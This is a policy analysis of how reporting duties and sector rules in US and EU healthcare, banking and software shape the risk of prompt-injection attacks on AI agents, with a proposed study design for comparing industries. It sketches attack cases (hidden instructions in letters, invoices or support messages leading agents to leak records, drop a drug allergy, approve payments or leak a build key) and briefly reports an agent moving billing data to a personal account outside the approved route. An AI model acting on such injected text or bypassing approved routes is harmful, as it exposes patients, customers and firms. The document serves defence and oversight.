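Legal duties to report incidents can distort the count in the same way. A company with such a duty has a reason to look for incidents and keep records of them, while a company without one may write off a strange refund and move on. The number that reaches an official list depends on three things:

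$$\text{reported incidents} = \text{actual incidents} \times \text{share noticed} \times \text{share of those reported}$$

Suppose banks have 100 incidents, notice 80% of them and report 90% of those. The official list would show 72. If shops have 200 incidents, notice 30% and report 20% of those, it would show 12. Shops would have had twice as many incidents as banks but appear to have had one sixth as many. An anonymous survey reduces reluctance to report, but it still misses incidents that nobody noticed.

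Reporting rules also determine which incidents are counted. A rule that covers only large thefts would miss hundreds of small ones, and a rule about personal data would miss a corrupted summary that stayed inside a hospital. Differences between two industries' official lists therefore reflect their reporting rules as well as their agents.

### Isolating the effect of industry

"Industry effect" could mean two things, and each needs its own study. The subject itself, such as medicine or travel, might change how a model behaves, perhaps because training made the model more careful with patients' records. Or typical agents in one industry might be easier to attack because of their tools, permissions and checks.

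To test the effect of industry, researchers could build one agent and change only its setting. The agent would read messages from passengers, patients or bank customers, and could refund a ticket at the airline, a bill at the hospital or a fee at the bank. All three versions would have the same refund limit, written policy and number of private records. Each attack would have a counterpart in every setting with the same goal and technique, so a request for a stranger's records at the hospital would have an equivalent at the airline.

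The researchers would also have to let attackers adapt, with an equal number of attempts in each setting. They should judge success by whether money moved or data left, so that an agent merely agreeing to a request doesn't count as a full success. They should test several models, including some that resist most attacks, because differences between industries can be hidden if a model gives in to nearly every attack.

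They could then estimate the effect of the setting with a statistical model such as this one:

$$\operatorname{logit}\,\Pr(Y = 1) = \beta_0 + \gamma_{\text{industry}} + \delta_{\text{model}} + \alpha_{\text{technique}} + \theta_{\text{goal}} + u_{\text{scenario}}$$

*Y* equals 1 when an attack succeeds. The logit is the logarithm of the odds of success, which lets the separate influences be added without producing a probability below 0 or above 1. The term *γ* is the difference between industries when the model, technique and attacker's goal are the same, and *u* allows for some scenarios being easier than others in any setting. Zhang used a similar equation to compare techniques, with terms for the business, model and judge but none for the attacker's goal, so a refund request and a request for medical records counted as the same kind of attack.

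The study would need far more than ten messages for each industry. Researchers would need about 290 independent scenarios per industry to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 30% at the usual 5% significance level. Running the same ten messages on more models would not solve this, because a badly chosen message affects the results for every model.

To study typical agents, researchers would have to test real ones. They could use copies of working agents from perhaps 20 companies in each industry, with invented records in place of real ones, and score each agent on the five features. If hospital agents failed more often than hotel agents overall, but not when agents with similar features were compared, the industry label would add no information beyond the five features. If a difference remained between similar agents, the researchers would have to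 look for something the features miss, such as a supplier that most hospitals share.

Few companies would volunteer for such a test if it might embarrass them. An insurer or regulator could make volunteering easier by collecting the results and publishing only averages. Companies would still have to provide a copy that behaves like the agent they use, with the same permissions and checks.

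## How regulation changes what is exposed

Banks and hospitals work under detailed security rules, but these rules don't necessarily make their agents safer than a software company's. They would if they required security controls, if those controls reduced what an attacker can reach, and if firms applied them to agents as well as to staff and ordinary software. Each of these conditions is only partly met. Some rules limit what an agent can open, but others require firms to connect their systems to outsiders, and the newest US guidance for banks sets no binding standard for agents.

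Whether firms apply the controls is especially uncertain. In October 2026 US regulators were asking banks what limits they place on agents, whether they can audit an agent's decisions and how they would shut one down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Michael Woodbridge of the accountancy firm Grant Thornton said in the same report that adoption often outpaces banks' ability to introduce controls. In healthcare, federal enforcement still focuses on basic duties such as analysing risks and responding to known vulnerabilities, according to the law firm Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*. An organisation that has not covered these basics for its existing software is unlikely to have done so for an agent.

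### Rules that limit access

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and its rules cover patient records at most healthcare providers and insurers. The minimum necessary standard requires these organizations to make reasonable efforts to use, disclose and request only the information a task needs. This is close to applying least privilege to information. A hospital that follows the standard would keep test results away from an agent that only sends appointment reminders.

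The standard gives less protection when the agent helps with treatment. It does not apply when one provider sends records to another for treatment or requests them for that purpose. It does apply to use inside a hospital, but the hospital may decide that the people treating a patient need the whole record, since a doctor cannot know in advance which old note will matter. An agent that summarises records can then lawfully read every scanned letter and imported note, where Goh and colleagues expect attackers to hide instructions. The standard can still keep the agent out of other patients' records, but it does little to protect the summary from those instructions.

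Banks use separation of duties, which prevents one person from completing a sensitive transaction alone. Federal security guidelines tell US banks to consider it for employees with access to customer information. If one employee prepares a payment and another approves it, a thief has to deceive or bribe both. But if the bank replaces both employees with agents that run on the same model and read the same invoice, one instruction hidden in that invoice may be enough to get a fraudulent payment prepared and approved. Clusmann and colleagues found that a second copy of a model gave little protection when it was given the same altered image as the first. Separation of duties protects the bank better if the approver is a person with separate evidence, or a fixed program like the one EFR proposes for refunds.

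In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive requires strong customer authentication for most online payments. The customer must give two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code from a phone. A hijacked assistant that has only the password cannot complete the payment. If the assistant can also read the customer's text messages, it may be able to collect the code, and the two proofs are no longer independent. The rule does not cover a bank's own refund agent, because the bank pays refunds without asking a customer to log in.

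### Rules that open systems to outsiders

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, US healthcare providers and the suppliers of certified record software must not unreasonably block access to electronic health information. Certified record systems must offer a standard interface through which patients can connect an app of their choice, and that app could run an AI agent. A hospital can refuse a connection for security reasons, but it has to act on a specific risk and treat similar apps alike, so a general distrust of AI would probably not be enough.

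The interface mostly lets apps read records, so a hijacked app could leak a patient's chart but not rewrite it. HIPAA generally stops protecting the records once they reach an app that the patient chose and that isn't operated for the hospital. The Federal Trade Commission can still require many such apps to report a breach. The hospital's access logs will not show what an app does with the records after receiving them.

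The rules also encourage providers to exchange records, so a large hospital's agent can end up reading a letter from a poorly protected clinic. The hospital cannot simply refuse such letters, because it needs them to treat people safely.

How an access-sharing rule changes a bank's exposure depends on what customers would do without it. The EU's payments directive requires banks to let licensed companies read account data or start payments if the customer agrees. This adds an entry point. But customers were already giving their passwords to budgeting apps, and a licensed company with limited access exposes them to less harm than an unlicensed one with a password. If most users of the new connections would otherwise have shared a password, the rule probably reduces exposure overall.

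The US has no working equivalent yet. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finalised a rule under section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act that would have made banks and card issuers share a customer's data at the customer's request. A federal court in Kentucky stopped the bureau from enforcing it a year later, as Orrick's *District court halts CFPB from enforcing Section 1033 rule* (2025) explains. The judge found that the plaintiffs were likely to win several of their claims and delayed the compliance dates until the bureau finishes reconsidering the rule. CFPB's *Personal financial data rights* confirms the stay.

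One of the bureau's questions is who may request data on a customer's behalf, according to DLA Piper's *CFPB rulemaking on personal financial data rights* (2025). The Dodd-Frank Act's definition of a consumer includes "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual, but Congress wrote it in 2010, long before language models could check bank balances. Depending on how broadly it is read, the definition could exclude the companies that make AI assistants or oblige banks to serve them.

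Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sent a new proposal, not yet public, to the White House office that reviews regulations. So when large banks blocked outside agents that October, they had no deadline for complying with a federal data-sharing rule and could largely choose which connections to accept.

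### Logs and incident reports

HIPAA's Security Rule requires organisations to log activity in systems that hold electronic patient records, review those logs regularly and give each user a unique identifier. As at a bank, investigators can reliably trace an agent's actions only if it has its own login rather than an employee's.

When someone obtains patient records improperly, the hospital must notify the patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must also notify the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) within that time. The hospital reports smaller breaches to HHS yearly.

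HIPAA breach notices would not cover many attacks on medical advice. If hidden text makes an agent leave a drug allergy out of a summary, no unauthorised person has received the patient's record. An outside vendor that discovered the tampering might have to tell the hospital, because HIPAA's definition of a security incident includes unauthorised changes to information. But the breach rule would generally not require the hospital to tell the patient.

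HHS proposed a stricter HIPAA Security Rule on 27 December 2024 (HHS, *Regulatory Initiatives*). It has since moved the expected final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work as a long-term action, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The existing rule still applies.

EU financial firms must report major incidents faster under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 and covers banks, insurers and most other financial companies. A firm must send a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the first, and a final one within about a month. Whether an incident is major depends partly on how many customers it affects, how long it lasts and what it costs.

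A single manipulated refund of €400 would not qualify. Several thousand might, because firms have to consider recurring incidents together if they share an apparent root cause. But someone first has to notice the common cause, which is difficult when each case looks like an ordinary refund dispute.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer must send a first warning within one day of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within three days. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, and within a month for a severe incident. Manufacturers file these reports through an online system run by ENISA, the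 EU's cybersecurity agency, and described in its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

A customer's complaint or a news story can start the countdown to the reporting deadline, and the duty to report continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. But the duty depends on a real attack. If the law had already applied when Khan warned Cline about its issue-sorting agent, his warning alone would not have required a report, because he had tested the injection on a copy of the repository. The unauthorised release six weeks later might have required one, because severe incidents include putting malicious code into a product, as TechTarget notes. Even then, Cline could have argued that OpenClaw was not malicious.

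The reporting duties therefore help other companies respond to attacks that have already worked, but do less to reveal weaknesses that only researchers have found. The act's wider product requirements, including secure design, apply from December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

### Slower repairs and unapproved tools

Critics of security regulation argue that it can leave systems open to attack for longer. If a fix needs several approvals, a known flaw stays in place until they are all granted. Staff who can't get a useful tool approved may also use one their employer doesn't know about.

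US banking regulators want to replace their 2023 guidance on suppliers because many banks treated it as strict requirements and applied heavy oversight to every supplier, whatever the risk. They also concluded that the guidance discouraged banks from working with newer companies, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*. Comments on the proposal closed on 16 November 2026. These conclusions are evidence that the guidance gave banks extra work and perhaps fewer suppliers to choose from, but the regulators did not measure how long banks took to fix security flaws. The regulators also have a reason to emphasise the burden of the old guidance, because they expect the proposal to count as deregulation under a presidential order.

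The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another US bank regulator, has asked how its technology examinations should assess patching, and how examiners can tell careful experiments from unsafe ones. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* also reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the bank regulators to withdraw changes that limit examiners' enforcement powers, arguing that the changes make banks more vulnerable to cyber threats.

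Some evidence counts against the idea that rules slow repairs. Since 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has advised that medical device manufacturers can usually issue routine security patches without a new review. A manufacturer that delays a patch to wait for the FDA may be misreading the rules, much as banks misread the supplier guidance. HHS's proposed Security Rule would give hospitals 15 days to install available patches for critical flaws, so postponing the rule removes pressure to repair quickly. Cline, which had no industry regulator to wait for, left its flaw open for 39 days after Khan's first report.

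Less is known about whether rules push staff towards unapproved tools. A doctor whose hospital takes nine months to approve a summarising agent might paste notes into a public chatbot. The hospital would have no contract with the chatbot's maker and no log of what the doctor shared. But people also use unapproved tools for convenience. At the manufacturer in the Glow Labs study, an agent put customers' billing records in a developer's personal account because the approved route did not work from the command line.

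A hospital could use its own network records to test whether slow approval of AI agents leads staff to use public chatbots. If visits to those chatbots fell sharply once staff had an approved agent, the delay was probably part of the cause. If visits hardly changed, faster approval would not solve the problem.

### One assistant in a hospital, a bank and a software firm

Suppose a vendor sells an assistant that reads a person's file and writes a one-page summary. It runs on another company's model. A US hospital uses it on patients' charts, a US bank uses it on loan applicants' files, and a software firm with customers in the EU uses it on support histories. In each case, somebody outside the organisation wrote part of the file. The main duties differ as follows:

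| | Hospital | Bank | Software firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Minimum necessary standard, though treatment can justify the whole chart | Federal security guidelines; the bank sets limits according to risk | No industry rule; EU data protection law limits the use of personal data |
| Vendor contract | HIPAA requires specific terms | Must require the vendor to protect customer information; terms on agents are optional | EU law requires specific terms if the vendor handles personal data |
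| Logs | Required for systems that hold electronic patient records | Examiners may ask for records of an agent's actions | No general duty for internal tools |
| Notices | Patients within 60 days of discovering a breach | Regulator within 36 hours of identifying a serious disruption; customers if misuse of their data has occurred or is reasonably possible | EU data protection authority, usually within 72 hours, if personal data leaks |

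The hospital's vendor is a "business associate", HIPAA's term for a company that handles patient records on a provider's behalf. Its contract with the hospital must limit how it uses the records and require it to safeguard them and report breaches. The same restrictions must bind any subcontractor that receives the records, which would include the model's supplier. A proper risk analysis should cover prompt injection, although HIPAA does not specifically require the vendor to test for it.

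If hidden text in a referral letter made the assistant send a chart to a stranger, the patient might not find out for months. The vendor has up to 60 days to tell the hospital, and the hospital often has another 60 days from then to tell the patient. The hospital can shorten the wait by requiring in its contract that the vendor report within a day or two.

The bank has more freedom to choose its contract terms. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework for examining banks' use of agents in November 2026. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* notes that a vendor may change the underlying model or add an agent to an existing product while the contract stays the same. It suggests that banks ask for notice of such changes, audit rights, limits on using customers' data for training and an agreed division of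 liability.

The law firm Mayer Brown, in *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), recommends boundaries that the bank can test. The contract could allow the summary assistant to open only the file of the applicant under review and forbid it to send messages or change records. It could also list when the assistant must stop and ask an employee. The OCC's framework suggests that banks may treat any activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. That would help security, because an assistant that opens a second applicant's file may be under an attacker's influence even if its summary is accurate.

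Banks' incident notice rules suit a system failure better than a hijacked agent. A bank must tell its regulator within 36 hours about an incident that seriously disrupts its business. Its vendor must alert the bank to an incident that disrupts or degrades the vendor's service for at least four hours, or is likely to. An assistant that quietly leaks files while producing summaries on time might trigger neither requirement. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) identifies the same gap in ordinary monitoring, which may not detect an agent that keeps running while it takes unauthorised actions.

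An EU bank would have firmer contract rules under DORA. It has to keep a register of its technology suppliers, and the contract must require the vendor to help during an incident. If the assistant supports an important function, the bank also needs inspection rights and a plan for leaving the vendor. These terms would let the bank investigate an attack properly, but they would not make the model better at ignoring hidden instructions.

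The software firm has the fewest duties that apply specifically to the assistant. Suppose a stranger's support message makes the assistant leak a password to the firm's build pipeline. If no personal data leaks, EU data protection law does not require the firm to report the incident. The Cyber Resilience Act probably does not either, because the assistant is an internal tool and not part of a product the firm sells. The assistant's vendor may also fall outside the act if it offers the assistant purely as an online service.

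The firm would have to report under the act if an attacker then used the password to put malicious code into its product, but by then its customers would already be at risk. The law's triggers fit the hospital better, because an attacker there would most want personal records. At a software firm, the most useful thing to steal is often a key, and the firm can lose one without a legal duty to tell anyone.

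### Rules written for people and fixed models

Many security rules are based on the assumption that a person with a login makes the decisions. A hospital can train a nurse to recognise a suspicious message and discipline one who looks up a neighbour's records, but neither measure works on a language model. Access logs can also show that an agent opened a chart at 10:04 without showing which sentence in a referral letter led it to do so. To reconstruct an attack, the hospital would also need the text in the agent's context and the tool calls that followed, and keeping that text creates another store of sensitive records to protect.

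Bank guidance on models was written with formulas in mind. A bank checks that a credit-scoring model has a sound design and that its predictions match what borrowers later do. The model then stays much the same until the bank changes it. In April 2026 US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on this work. The new guidance, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into numerical estimates. It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. Examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, even on the models it does cover.

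The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains that agents are still subject to the general risk-management expectations for banks. The OCC then addressed agents directly on 4 November in *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the US government's new name for AI, adopted under an executive order that October. Under the framework, examiners look mainly at the possible consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank has given the system, and how closely people supervise it. For example, a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents (OCC, 2026).

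Steptoe highlights the framework's warning that testing a system once may not be enough if its behaviour can change. Suppose the bank tests its summary assistant in January. The vendor switches to a newer model in March and rewrites the standing instructions in April, and in May the bank lets the assistant email applicants. The January results would no longer describe the system in use. Even without a change to the model, the email tool could turn a harmless misreading into a leak.

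The framework avoids part of this problem by ranking agents according to each use. Its seven factors, which include reversibility, autonomy and data sensitivity, overlap with the features that distinguish one deployment from another. None explicitly covers who can write what the agent reads, although the framework addresses prompt injection under cybersecurity. The lowest of its four tiers is for uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. The highest is for agents with significant autonomy that could affect customers or money, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). The summary assistant would not qualify for the lowest tier, because it reads customers' files. It could move to the highest if the bank let it approve loans.

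The framework is nonbinding guidance for examiners. It creates no new requirements and mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, as Mayer Brown observes. US rules do not currently require a bank to defend its agents in a particular way, but banks still have reason to read the framework because it previews the questions examiners will ask.

Medical-device policy deals with software changes more directly. Under a US law passed in 2022, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. If the FDA approves it, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a plan for AI should include the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and an assessment of their effects.

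Planning changes in advance works well for a program that looks for tumours in scans, which its maker might expect to retrain on images from new scanners. It works less well for an agent. The agent's maker may not control when the supplier updates the underlying model, and a hospital might add a tool that the plan didn't mention. A false note in the agent's memory can also change its advice without anyone releasing a new version.

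US law exempts certain clinical decision-support software from medical device rules, provided that it does not analyse medical images and that the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. An agent that summarises notes may qualify. The exemption relies on the clinician's review, which is a weak safeguard when an attacker has removed something from the summary.

The EU AI Act sets more specific duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must keep automatic logs, allow effective human oversight and resist outsiders' attempts to manipulate their behaviour. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the act, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. A tool that only summarises records may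 fall into neither group, but the bank's assistant could become high-risk if it began scoring loan applicants.

The act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly. This rule is workable for a machine that is finished when it leaves the factory, but when an agent's supplier replaces the model every few months, companies and regulators will have to decide which updates count as significant changes.
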